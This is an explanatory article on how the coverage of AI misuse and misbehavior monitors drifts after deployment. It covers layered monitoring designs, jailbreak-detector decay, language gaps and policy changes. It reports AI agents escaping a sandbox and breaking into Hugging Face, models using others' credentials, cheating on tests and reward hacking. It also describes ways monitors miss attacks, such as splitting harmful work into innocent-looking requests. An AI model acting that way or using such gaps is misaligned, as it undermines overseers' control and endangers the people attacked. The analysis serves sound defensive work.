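# Drift in the coverage of AI misuse and misbehavior monitors after deployment

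## What do AI monitors do, and what does it mean for their coverage to drift?

An AI monitor is an automated system that inspects the inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions of a deployed AI model and flags or blocks cases that look harmful. Both model developers and businesses that build products on their models run monitors. They need monitors because a model trained to refuse harmful requests and follow its instructions still sometimes fails, and those failures add up across millions of conversations.

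Before launch, the operator tests the monitor and finds that it catches, say, 95 percent of the harmful cases in a test set. After launch, new users bring new languages and purposes, the company adds products and replaces the model, and people who want to do harm try other methods. Drift is any such change that alters how well the monitor performs. It can make the 95 percent figure out of date even when every part of the monitor still runs as its engineers built it.

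### What monitors watch and what they read

Some monitors watch users for misuse, meaning a person using an AI system to do harm, for instance by asking a chatbot for help with a weapon. Others watch models for misbehavior, meaning an AI system acting against its instructions or its operator's intent. For example, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models in the company's own audits used other people's credentials to complete their tasks.

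A conversation usually contains enough evidence to judge whether the user wants something harmful. When a model misbehaves, the user's request may have been innocent, and the evidence is in what the model did next. This difference matters most for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps by running commands, opening files and calling other software. Engineers call each step a tool call.

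Even misuse monitors differ in what they read. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a roundup of research papers, compares a monitor from Anthropic with one from Google DeepMind. Anthropic's classifies the prompt and answer together, looking for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google DeepMind's reads only prompts, looking for requests for help with cyberattacks. A monitor that reads only prompts can classify a request before the model starts to answer, but an ambiguous prompt is easier to judge alongside the answer.

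Both systems start with an activation probe, a small classifier whose input is the model's activations instead of the text itself. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Since the model computes them anyway, running a probe takes very little extra computation. A language model, which is slower and needs more computation, then examines the cases that the probe flags. Probes can also detect misbehavior. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way its work is scored instead of doing the work, and presents them as efficient enough for real-time use at scale.

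A monitor may also read the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents analyzed both chain of thought and tool use after each session ended, and sent suspicious cases to human reviewers (Tarre, March 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*).

A monitor can block activity on the spot or review it afterwards. OpenAI's list of safeguards against misuse of the GPT-5.6 model family, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-5.6*, includes real-time checks during generation as well as account-level signals, monitoring and enforcement. A real-time check has to decide within moments, and each false alarm interrupts legitimate work. A later review can use a stronger model and far more context, but the harm may already have happened. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists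 blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate measures, though both depend on automated judgments that can miss cases.

### A layered system: OpenAI, October 2026

Large operators combine several of these designs. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system with four numbered layers, followed by a human response. OpenAI had expanded the system after agents running an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July escaped their sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain them) and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Among press reports, those in the Indian business outlet NDTV Profit and the Spanish-language outlet Diario TI describe the layers most fully.

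Layer 0 consists of activation probes. OpenAI tunes them to catch as many concerning cases as possible, accepting the resulting false alarms, and also forwards a random 5 percent of the activity that the probes don't flag. Internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, goes straight to the next layer, as do frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which the company trains its most advanced models by rewarding successful attempts.

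At Layer 1, a language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool calls, with the context the agent had when it acted. It checks for deception, unauthorized actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. For the two streams that skip the probes, this review runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free room in its context window (the text a model can take in at once). NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving toward checks no more than 30 minutes apart for these streams.

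A flag at Layer 1 starts an investigating agent at Layer 2. The investigator can review the suspected agent's whole history, look up what an evaluation was for, reconstruct the order of events, and write and run code in an isolated environment to examine evidence. OpenAI runs a security investigator for cases that may need intervention, such as unauthorized access, and an alignment investigator for behavior worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

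On sensitive workloads, Layer 3 compares the agent's transcript with evidence from outside the conversation, such as network logs, system telemetry and records of earlier incidents, before it decides whether to alert a person. On workloads without this step, the Layer 2 security investigator can alert people directly. Where OpenAI has enabled paging, a high-priority alert usually reaches its security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts pause the workload automatically.

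The review runs alongside training without delaying it, and a flag does not change the model's training reward. OpenAI keeps flags out of the reward because penalizing a model for revealing bad conduct in its chain of thought could teach it to hide the conduct instead of stopping it. For some outside customers of its most capable models, OpenAI runs an adapted version of the review that can pause a conversation and alert the customer's own security team but does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's human reviewers.

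### Threshold, recall and false positive rate

Most classifiers produce a score, and the monitor flags every case that scores at or above a threshold the operator chooses.

- Recall is the share of the harmful cases inspected that the monitor flags. If it flags 95 of 100, recall is 0.95 and the false negative rate is 0.05.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Because harm is rare, even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. In an invented example, a service handles a million cases a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 1 percent would produce 95 correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones, too many for a team of people to read every day.

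Layering monitors can avoid this problem. Suppose a probe flags 99 percent of the harmful cases and 10 percent of the harmless ones. A reviewing model then upholds 97 percent of the harmful cases it receives and 2 percent of the harmless ones. Finally, an investigator upholds 99 percent of the remaining harmful cases and 5 percent of the remaining harmless ones. Multiplying these rates gives a recall of 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 0.95, and a false positive rate of 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 10,000. People now receive about 95 real cases and 100 false alarms a day, which they can manage.

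The multiplication also explains why OpenAI tunes its probes so permissively. A harmful case that one layer misses normally never reaches the next, so later layers can't recover it. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 paper, found that probes and text classifiers make uncorrelated errors, and argued for combining them on that basis. But the full benefit comes only if both inspect the same case and either can flag it, because in a strict sequence the text classifier never receives the cases the probe missed.

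### Why a launch figure describes only the test traffic

A monitor's recall is an average over the cases in a particular test, so it changes when the mix of cases changes, even if the monitor stays the same.

Suppose that 80 percent of the harmful cases in a launch test are short chatbot requests, of which the monitor flags 99 percent, and 20 percent are long agent sessions, of which it flags 79 percent. Overall recall is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.79, which is 0.95. A year later, agents have become popular and harmful activity is split evenly between the two types. Overall recall is now 0.89, even though the classifier and its recall on each type are unchanged.

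That example is mild because the test contained both types. Some types appear in no launch test. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes "unknown unknowns" that arise only once models are exposed to the full range of real-world use. In its account of how it measures alignment, OpenAI also acknowledges that the results of live monitoring depend on the workloads models happen to encounter and on the failures the monitors can detect.

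### Coverage as a product

Even an up-to-date recall figure leaves out a good deal. It counts only the cases that the monitor inspected, and it ends at the flag, whether or not anyone did anything about it. What an operator wants to know is coverage, the share of all harmful activity in a deployment that is seen, flagged and acted on in time:

coverage = share of harmful activity seen × recall × share of flags acted on in time

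Each factor applies only to the cases that remain after the previous one, so the last factor concerns only correct flags. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's text gives no numerical detection rates, so the numbers below are invented. They show how a monitor handles 1,000 harmful cases at launch, and again after some activity has moved to places it does not reach.

| | At launch | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
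| Seen by the monitor | 980 (0.98) | 800 (0.80) |
| Flagged | 931 (0.95) | 760 (0.95) |
| Acted on in time | 838 (0.90) | 684 (0.90) |
| Coverage | about 0.84 | about 0.68 |

The number of harmful cases that are not stopped has nearly doubled, from 162 to 316. Anyone who retests the classifier on the traffic it receives will still measure a recall of 0.95 and may well conclude that nothing is wrong.

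OpenAI has had weaknesses in both outer factors, the share of activity seen and the response to alerts. Diario TI reports that the July incident began in evaluations where the company's misbehavior monitors were not running. The share seen for that workload was therefore zero, regardless of how good the classifier was. False alarms also kept OpenAI from running paging around the clock for all traffic. Only alerts from frontier training could page a responder at any hour; alerts on other traffic were limited to working hours, and paging for internal Codex traffic was off. The company said it was working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

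How quickly a monitor must raise an alert depends on the harm. When OpenAI replayed the July incident through its strengthened system, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. That would have been early enough, but OpenAI was reconstructing an incident it already understood. A live case in September is better evidence. Within 15 minutes, the monitors flagged a model that had reached the internet from a supposedly isolated training environment, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The same response would count as a miss if the harm were complete within seconds.

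### Three kinds of drift

The middle factor, recall, depends on how well the monitor matches its traffic. Statisticians distinguish three ways this match can fail.

The inputs can change. A spam filter that learned from scams written as text starts to receive scams sent as pictures of text. These are still scams, and no more common than before, but the filter lets them through because they look different. Statisticians call this covariate shift. This happened to the invented monitor above when agent sessions became popular.

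The frequency of harm can change, which is called label shift. A flu test may be equally accurate all year, but a positive result deserves much more trust in January than in July, when hardly anyone has flu. If harmful cases in the layered example rise from 100 to 1,000 a day, recall stays at 0.95, but misses rise from 5 to 50 a day and the alerts that people must handle rise from roughly 195 to 1,050. If the team stays the same size, the share of alerts it acts on in time falls. When harm becomes rarer, reviewers see almost nothing but false alarms, and someone proposes raising the threshold, which would lower recall.

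The definition of harm can also change, which is concept drift in the narrow sense. When airports began to restrict liquids, passengers packed the same bottles and the scanners produced the same images, but a bottle of water that had been fine the day before was now prohibited. Similarly, when an AI company rewrites its usage policy, it changes which cases its monitor should flag. Old test sets don't help detect this drift, because their labels (the trusted judgments of which cases were harmful) follow the old rule, so the monitor scores as well on them as it did before.

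### Why a miss raises no error signal

A monitor's misses are harder to notice than its false alarms. When a monitor wrongly flags something, a reviewer sees the case or a blocked user complains. A harmful case that scores below the threshold passes and leaves the same record as the harmless cases around it, and the person who got what they wanted has no reason to report it.

An operator also can't tell from the number of flags whether a monitor's coverage has drifted. Suppose a monitor that used to raise 95 correct flags a day now raises 70. Harmful activity may have fallen from 100 cases a day to 74 with recall unchanged at 0.95, or it may have stayed at 100 while recall fell to 0.70. The operator's charts look the same in both cases, and the operator may favor the first explanation because it is better news.

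A low count of detected misconduct is good news only when separate evidence shows that the monitor still catches the misconduct that occurs. METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, raised this problem after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The model cheated more than any public model METR had tested, but METR took some comfort in how visible the cheating was, because more serious problems would then probably come to light too. METR warned that it might become more worried if future models showed far less bad conduct, because they might have learned to evade detection. An operator needs the number of misses to compute recall, and the misses are in the unflagged traffic, which by default nobody labels.

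## How much does a fixed detector lose as attackers change their methods?

Outsiders can't label an AI company's private traffic, but they can collect attacks with known dates and labels and run a detector over them in date order. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) did this for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse. They trained a detector on one month of data and left it unchanged for the next nine. Its false negative rate rose from 0.2 percent to 5.5 percent.

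There is no known comparable measurement on newer traffic, so the answer depends largely on these two figures and how the team obtained them.

### A dated set of attacks

The dataset runs from February to December 2023 and holds 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a public chatbot. WildChat was unfiltered, so it probably contained some jailbreaks too. To find them, the team had a model answer every prompt, checked the answers automatically for harmful content, and manually reviewed the 1,200 prompts whose answers failed the check, finding 54 jailbreaks.

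About 900 of the dataset's jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, which gathers dated prompts from Reddit, Discord and similar places. Its labels were too loose for training a detector. Removing duplicates left 2,674 prompts that JailbreakHub listed as jailbreaks, and the team threw out 1,736 of these, including harmless prompts and role-play stories that served only one purpose.

The other 3,000 jailbreaks are simulated, using templates from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted reusable jailbreaks and voted on them. The team recovered 76 usable templates from 188 archived snapshots of the site, and treated each one as first appearing on the day it received the most net votes. They then randomly sampled ten attacks for every day of the period. About half the sampling favored templates with many votes, to imitate newcomers who copy well-known ones. The rest favored templates whose votes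 were rising fastest, to imitate people who follow the latest methods. The team attached a different harmful request to each attack.

So most of the dates record when a template was popular on one website, and each template appears about 40 times on average. These data are a reasonable proxy for attacks people shared publicly, but they provide little information about attacks people kept private.

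The experiment measures covariate shift, because the main thing that changes is the content of the attacks. The team assumes that a prompt's correct label never changes, which rules out policy changes, and simulates a constant ten attacks a day.

### Reading the two figures

The detector is a version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, that the team trained further to classify prompts. They averaged its error rates over 28-day windows, because a single day contains too few attacks to give a stable rate. Both headline figures hold at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, or one false alarm per thousand harmless prompts. Piet and colleagues also give results for a looser threshold:

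| Share of jailbreaks missed by the fixed detector | At a 0.1% false positive rate | At a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Soon after training | 0.2% | not reported |
| Average over the nine months | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Last month | 5.5% | 2.5% |

Accepting ten times as many false alarms more than halves the misses in the last month.

With 5.5 percent of jailbreaks missed, recall is still 94.5 percent, which many operators would be happy to report. But the miss rate is about 27 times what it was at the start. The dataset has about 390 jailbreaks a month, so misses rose from roughly one a month to roughly 21.

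Those misses are probably concentrated among the newer attacks, since the detector learned from older ones that people kept using. If four fifths of the last month's attacks were familiar and the detector caught them all, it would have missed more than a quarter of the unfamiliar ones. An attacker using the latest methods would then go undetected at that higher rate, not the average one.

The exact size of the loss is uncertain. The nine-month averages come from ten training runs and have a margin of about two percentage points either way, while the last-month figures come from a single run. With so few misses and so few templates, one newly popular template could account for many of the misses. The evidence that performance declined is stronger, because the detector's confidence in each day's lowest-scoring jailbreak also fell gradually over the period.

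A steady climb from 0.2 to 5.5 percent would average about 2.9 percent, but the actual average was 4.2 percent. This suggests that much of the drop in recall came early, in which case waiting most of a year to retest would be a poor choice. However, the margin of error is just wide enough to allow for a steady climb.

Detectors that use less compute lost more. At a 1 percent false positive rate, the fixed Llama detector's recall was 1.8 percentage points lower than that of the same model retrained every week on correct labels. The gap was 6.2 points for TinyLlama, a model about a third of the size, and 3.5 points for a small classifier on top of a frozen language model, which is close in design to an activation probe. The results for these two designs come from single runs, but they matter for layered systems, which tend to put the detector that uses the least compute first. If probes lose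 recall faster than the language models behind them, the first layer will be where new attacks get through.

### Which way the limits push the result

Most of the limits of *JailbreaksOverTime* probably make the loss look smaller than it would be on a real service.

The most important assumption Piet and colleagues make is that attackers are unaware of the detector and do not try to evade it. In practice, a person whose prompt is blocked can try another wording. Repeated attempts shift the traffic toward prompts the detector misses, so a fixed detector should lose recall faster than it did in the experiment.

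The team also restricted the data to attacks that people wrote by hand and could reuse for any harmful request, since they believe most jailbreaks in circulation are of this type. This limit, too, makes the measured loss smaller than it should be, because reusable attacks are the easiest to keep up with. People copy them repeatedly, so one month of training data contains much of what will circulate the next month. Attacks tailored to one request vary more, and software can produce new ones in bulk. When the team tested two kinds of machine-generated attack that the dataset does not contain, even a detector retrained weekly caught only 10 percent of the successful attacks of one kind and 14 percent of the other.

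Every attack in the data is a single prompt. Leaving out attacks that develop over a conversation almost certainly makes the detector's recall look higher than it is. The effect on the measured decline in recall is harder to judge. If a detector is as bad at these attacks at launch as it is a year later, they lower its recall over time only if attackers use them more often. Attackers probably do, since those who are blocked look for something that works.

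The loss measured on 2023 chat data could be higher or lower than the loss today. Today's agent sessions contain long files and tool calls, which give both users and attackers more room to change than the simple chats of 2023 did. That suggests a larger loss now. But jailbreaking was new in 2023 and people were finding new methods almost daily, and a large company today can train a bigger detector on far more varied attacks, which suggests a smaller loss. The 2023 result is probably too low for monitors of agents, but it is hard to say whether it is too low or too high for monitors of ordinary chat.

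Two features of the dataset bias the measured loss in opposite directions. Each template is dated by its most popular day, which is later than its first appearance. Some attacks that an operator could have collected in the first month therefore count as new, which exaggerates the loss. But the harmless prompts and the attacks come from different websites, so the detector may have learned to distinguish the websites as well as the intentions behind the prompts. That would help it all year and hide part of the loss.

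For a public service with persistent attackers, then, 5.5 percent after nine months is more likely to be too low than too high.

### Newer data, and the record from malware

A second dated series, on traffic from 2025 or 2026, would answer much of this question. None has surfaced, partly because dated data is hard to get. Piet and colleagues had to build their own dataset because privacy restrictions kept them from testing on model providers' traffic and most public collections of jailbreaks are undated. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review of methods in security research, notes a similar problem outside AI: most security benchmarks lack a usable time axis. Drift can't be measured from a single snapshot, however it is divided into training and test data.

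AI companies have dated records of misuse. Anthropic, for example, analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Records like these include only the attackers a company caught, so they can show how attackers' methods change but not what share of attackers got through.

Malware detection has a longer record. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that published results for Android malware detectors were commonly inflated, partly because researchers had split their data without regard to time, so a detector could train on apps newer than those in its test. When researchers test detectors only on apps newer than the training data, the decline in performance over time is clear.

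Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *LAMDA*, using more than a million Android apps. They trained four standard detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014. The best detector missed 1.7 percent of malicious apps from those two years, 50.5 percent of those from 2016 and 2017, and 64.1 percent of those from 2018 to 2025. Over the same periods, its false positive rate fell from 2.7 percent to 1.9 percent and then 1.3 percent, so tracking false positives alone would have suggested that the detector was improving.

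The decay was also uneven. The detectors got much worse between 2016 and 2017, did somewhat better on apps from 2019 to 2022, and got worse again between 2023 and 2024, so a good result one year did not guarantee a good result the next. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) still found clear decay over time when they gave detectors richer inputs, covering how each app behaves when it runs as well as what its files contain.

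These percentages are not a forecast for AI monitors. No sensible company would leave a malware detector unchanged for eleven years, and the detectors in *LAMDA* worked from lists of app features, whereas a language model starts with broad knowledge of how people write. But the pattern carries over to AI monitors in that misses can rise steeply while false alarms, which people notice, stay rare.

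### When no single request is harmful

All of these tests give the detector one prompt or app at a time, each with its own label. Labeling items separately doesn't work when attackers divide a harmful project into so many small pieces that no single piece shows what the project is for.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, describes a Chinese-speaking group that used Anthropic's model Claude to run an espionage operation against roughly 50 organizations, including several government agencies. A lead agent split the work among many subagents, which worked in parallel. The system saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, so each session could resume where an earlier one had stopped. Some of the work continued while the operators were away.

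Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* connects this operation to a weakness in safeguards that screen one request at a time: each step of an attack may look harmless on its own. In the clearest example, an earlier campaign against about 30 targets, the attackers broke their work into "small, seemingly innocent tasks" for Claude to carry out, according to Anthropic's account quoted in Fortune (2025).

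Anthropic reports that the way of working it documented in November 2025 spread in less than a year to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. But it says it picked its most notable cases and that they aren't typical of misuse, so nobody can calculate from them what share of harmful activity now takes this form.

For such an operation, a monitor that scores single requests judges too little activity at once. An intruder and a company's own security staff might both send a request to check which of the company's servers run outdated software. If the wording is the same, the monitor has to give both requests the same score. A threshold that catches 90 percent of the intruder's requests will also flag 90 percent of the matching requests from staff. Recall then equals the false positive rate, so the monitor does no better than flagging requests at random.

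Retraining can't fix this, however frequent. Someone has to label the intruder's request before the monitor can learn from it. If they label it "harmless," which is fair for the request taken alone, the monitor will keep letting such requests through. If they label it "harmful" because an investigator later discovered its purpose, the training data will contain the same words under both labels, and the monitor might start to block security staff. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the request doesn't contain the information that separates the two cases.

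Retesting the jailbreak detector on new single prompts would not reveal the problem either. It could score 99.8 percent and still miss every operation of this kind, because the monitor inspected every request but not the operation as a whole, which was the harmful case.

A monitor that looks at many requests together can do better, because weak evidence adds up. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that each request from an attacker's account is of a type attackers send 1.1 times as often as other users do. One such request is almost no evidence of an attack. After 100 of them from the same account, the odds that it belongs to an attacker have risen by a factor of 1.1^100, or about 13,800, which makes an attacker more likely than not. Real requests within one project resemble each other, so the evidence would build up more slowly in practice. OpenAI's investigating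 agent, which can read another agent's whole history, and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which look for patterns across requests, both rely on combining evidence in this way.

A larger unit has its own drawbacks. By the hundredth request, some of the harm may already have happened. The operator also has to work out which requests belong together when they come from different sessions and subagents. Stolen access keys, which several groups in Anthropic's report used, make this harder because the attackers' activity appears under a legitimate customer's name.

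Drift is also harder to measure for complete operations, because an operator can collect thousands of harmful prompts for a test but may know of only a few dozen complete operations. If a monitor catches 48 out of 50, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 86 to 99 percent. A decline as large as the one in *JailbreaksOverTime* would fit inside that range, so a test of this size could not reliably detect it.

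## What happens when the users, their languages and the definition of misuse change?

Coverage can also fall when nobody is trying to get past the monitor. Suppose a hypothetical monitor flags 95 percent of harmful cases in English and 60 percent of those in other languages. At launch, 90 percent of harmful cases are in English, so overall recall is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 0.915. As the product becomes popular abroad, the English share of harmful cases drops to 60 percent, and recall falls to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60, or 0.81. Misses per thousand harmful cases rise from 85 to 190. As in the earlier example of agent sessions, only the mix of cases has changed.

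Overall recall falls by the gap between the two recalls multiplied by the share of harmful traffic that moved, which is 0.35 × 0.30, or about 0.105. An operator can measure the gap before launch, though it can't control how much traffic moves.

A target for average recall gives a company little reason to improve a monitor's recall in less common languages. If English cases outnumber the rest nine to one, a monitor can average 0.90 while missing many cases in other languages. That monitor would fail before deployment if the company required a recall of at least 0.85 in every language it serves. A monitor that meets this requirement also has an overall recall of at least 0.85 for any mix of those languages, because an average can't be lower than the lowest figure in it. The company has to check each language separately, because a recall of 0.60 for "other languages" could be an average of 0.90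 in Spanish and 0.30 in Bengali.

### How large the language gaps are

A recall of 0.60 may look pessimistic, but at least one published classifier has come close to it. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) gives results for several safety classifiers on 100 plainly harmful prompts in six languages. Researchers in this field usually report F1, a score that combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. With no harmless prompts in the set, there can be no false alarms, so an F1 score converts directly into recall. Read that way, the results are:

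| Recall on 100 harmful prompts | English | French | Chinese | Japanese | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) | 98% | 88% | 85% | 82% | 88% | 61% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 98% | 94% | 90% | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| ShieldGemma (2 billion) | 52% | 48% | 45% | 43% | 44% | 35% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 83% | 82% | 87% | 78% | 79% | 74% |

The small and large versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, perform equally well in English, but in Bengali the small one's score drops 37 points and the large one's only 7. An operator who tested both only in English would see no reason to pay for the larger one.

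Monitors do not always work best in English, so testing each language is safer than guessing which is weakest. The larger ShieldGemma, from Google, did slightly better in Chinese than in English, though a four-point difference on 100 prompts could be chance. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports something similar for models' own refusals, a separate safeguard from monitors. Of 61 model configurations, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training text.

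In a broader comparison, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, trained a classifier on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages and tested it against existing ones. They made a test set of 29,000 items by translating an English set and carrying over its labels. They also used older sets, including MultiJail, which has risky prompts in ten languages, and a set of prompts that switch languages partway through. The table shows F1 scores on the last two sets. The English scores on both were almost identical for these classifiers.

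| F1 score | English | Other languages | Mixed languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD Judge | 91 | 38 | 50 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 83 | 67 | 74 |
| Google's moderation service | 83 | 81 | 82 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 80 | 78 | 80 |
| PolyGuard (7 billion) | 94 | 86 | 89 |

In English, MD Judge scores 11 points higher than Llama Guard 3, but in the other languages it scores half as much. Training in many languages helps, but even PolyGuard, which was trained this way, loses eight points outside English.

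Results for mixed-language prompts fall between those in the other two columns, perhaps because the English words give a classifier something to recognize. People who speak several languages often write this way without meaning to hide anything. *Going PLACES* (2026) examined mixed-language prompts that testers in the Global South had written for image generators. A text filter checked each original and its English translation, and for 2.13 percent of the prompts it flagged only the translation. The share of harmful prompts it missed would be larger, because the 2.13 percent is a share of all prompts. If the filter flagged a fifth of the translations, for example, it missed about one in ten of those in their original mixed-language form.

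Translated tests probably understate the gap, because a translated prompt still describes a situation that an English speaker thought of. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *AfriGuard*, which covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. They had a language model invent scenarios for specific countries, and people from those countries checked that the scenarios were realistic. Each scenario was turned into two harmless prompts and two harmful ones, so a classifier could not succeed just by recognizing a sensitive topic. Native speakers then labeled the prompts and checked the machine translations. The final test set has about 1,000 prompts per language.

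Nearly half of the specialized safety classifiers scored 53.1 percent or less. Random guessing would score about 50 percent, since about half of the prompts are harmful and the score averages over both classes. General-purpose language models did better at the same task. But the small classifiers that Azime and colleagues trained on the new data were competitive with models up to 30 times their size.

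Some of a language gap may come from the threshold instead of the classifier. *SEA-Guard* (2026) reports that Azure AI Content Safety, a commercial filter from Microsoft, has F1 scores of 57.5 in English, 26.7 in Tagalog and 21.2 in Burmese. On a measure that summarizes performance across all thresholds, Tagalog is much closer to English (76.1 against 80.0), so the filter ranks Tagalog prompts from harmless to harmful nearly as well. Its false positive rate is much lower in Tagalog (3.2 percent against 7.2), which suggests that it generally gives Tagalog prompts lower scores and that too few harmful ones reach the threshold. A lower threshold for Tagalog could recover much of the loss. It would help less in Burmese, where the threshold-free measure is only 69.3.

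Enforcing a recall floor for each language takes a lot of labeling. If the floor is 85 percent, a hundred harmful prompts are enough to show that a monitor with a recall of 61 percent falls short, but a monitor that catches 90 of them could still have a true recall of 83 percent. Automated labeling reduces the work only partly. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) concluded that a language model can judge responses first but that people still need to check it, especially when the harm is subtle.

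### Weak at launch, or worse since launch?

All of these studies tested each classifier only once, so they show that the classifiers were weak in some languages from the start, but not whether they got worse. An operator's overall recall falls when more of the harmful traffic arrives in those weaker languages. For the small Llama Guard, moving 30 percent of harmful traffic from English to Bengali would lower recall by about 11 percentage points on prompts like those in the test.

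Recall could also decline within one language as slang changes or people start writing it in a different script. Measuring this would require dated data for each language, like the jailbreak series that Piet and colleagues built, and none of these multilingual studies has it.

To do this calculation, an operator needs to know how its harmful traffic divides between languages. The monitor's own flags give a biased estimate, because the monitor misses a larger share of harmful cases in the languages where it is weaker. In the invented example, the share of harmful cases that are outside English rises from 10 to 40 percent, but among the cases the monitor catches, it rises from 7 to 30 percent. The language mix of all traffic is a better guide, because the operator can measure it without relying on the monitor, although harmful requests may be more common in some languages than in others.

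### The self-harm detector

The text that reaches a monitor can change just as much when the language stays the same. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, describe a self-harm detector trained on Reddit posts and then applied to prompts and responses from a company's internal use of language models.

The team used 40,000 posts, most of them for training, and treated those from a forum about suicide as self-harm and those from a general forum for teenagers as harmless. The detector's recall was 96 percent on held-out posts from the same two forums but 36 percent on 20,000 items from the company's logs. Five people had labeled the logs independently, and the team kept only items on which all five agreed, so the detector missed fairly clear cases.

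The published percentages imply that the log sample contained 89 harmful items, of which the detector caught 32. It also raised 74 false alarms, so about seven in ten of its flags were wrong. Zhang and Ren write in their abstract that false refusals make such detectors almost unusable, but this detector also missed 57 harmful items. Its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, still rose from 97.2 to 99.4 percent, because almost everything in the logs was harmless and the detector let it through.

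Zhang and Ren hypothesized that text written by machines differs from text written by people, and that people use language models for a far wider range of subjects than the two forums covered.

To test the first, they had a model paraphrase the Reddit test posts and ran the original detector on the paraphrases. Recall fell from 96 to 70 percent, while the false positive rate barely changed. An automated similarity score suggested that the paraphrases kept the meaning, but one published example omits the sentence where the writer mentions feeling alone, so some of the drop in recall may be due to missing content. The logs also include prompts written by people, so machine-written text can't explain the whole failure.

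To test the second hypothesis, they ran the detector on logs, had people check what it flagged, and collected the false alarms. After removing duplicates, they added the false alarms to the training data as a third class, "neutral." The retrained detector caught 83 of the 89 harmful items, a recall of 93 percent, with only 18 false alarms. Its recall on Reddit posts stayed at 97 percent. A simpler version, which replaced the teenagers' posts with the false alarms, caught 85 harmful items but raised 28 false alarms.

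Harmless text from the setting where the detector had to work therefore raised its recall. A plausible explanation is that the first detector had learned to tell one forum from the other, and that more varied harmless text forced it to rely on signs of self-harm instead. The experiment doesn't show whether the new subjects or the machine-written text mattered more, because the logs introduced both together.

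Zhang and Ren also don't say whether they used separate logs for training and testing. Any overlap would artificially improve the false alarm count more than the recall, because the log items they added were all harmless.

This detector was already at 36 percent on the first day it ran on the logs, rather than declining to that level over time. The 96 percent was true only of Reddit. A monitor that has worked well for a year can fail in the same way when a new group of users arrives with different subjects and writing habits.

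### When the definition of harm changes

In the studies above, the correct label for each case stayed the same. An operator can also change the correct label by redefining misuse, which is concept drift in the narrow sense.

Anthropic broadened its biology safeguards as its models became more capable. According to its September 2026 threat report, the safeguards on 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons. Tests had shown that those models were well below the level needed to help an expert do dangerous research. Anthropic can't say the same of its newest models, so it restricts Claude Fable 5 from helping with a wide range of dual-use research, which could serve either medicine or weapons.

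Two cases in the report show how changing the definition of misuse can change a monitor's score. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom peptides and software to optimize them, and another used it to redesign toxins. Anthropic's classifier let most of this work through "by design," because its purpose was to keep novices away from known weapons. Its decisions were correct for that purpose, but would probably count as misses under Fable 5's wider rules, which cover toxicology and molecular design.

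Suppose a test set contains 100 harmful cases under the old definition, and a monitor flags 95 of them. A new policy reclassifies 100 dual-use cases from harmless to harmful, and the monitor flags 20 of those. Recall falls from 0.95 to 0.575 (115 of 200), although neither the monitor nor the traffic has changed. Recall measured with the old labels would still be 0.95. The false positive rate improves, because 20 former false alarms are now correct flags.

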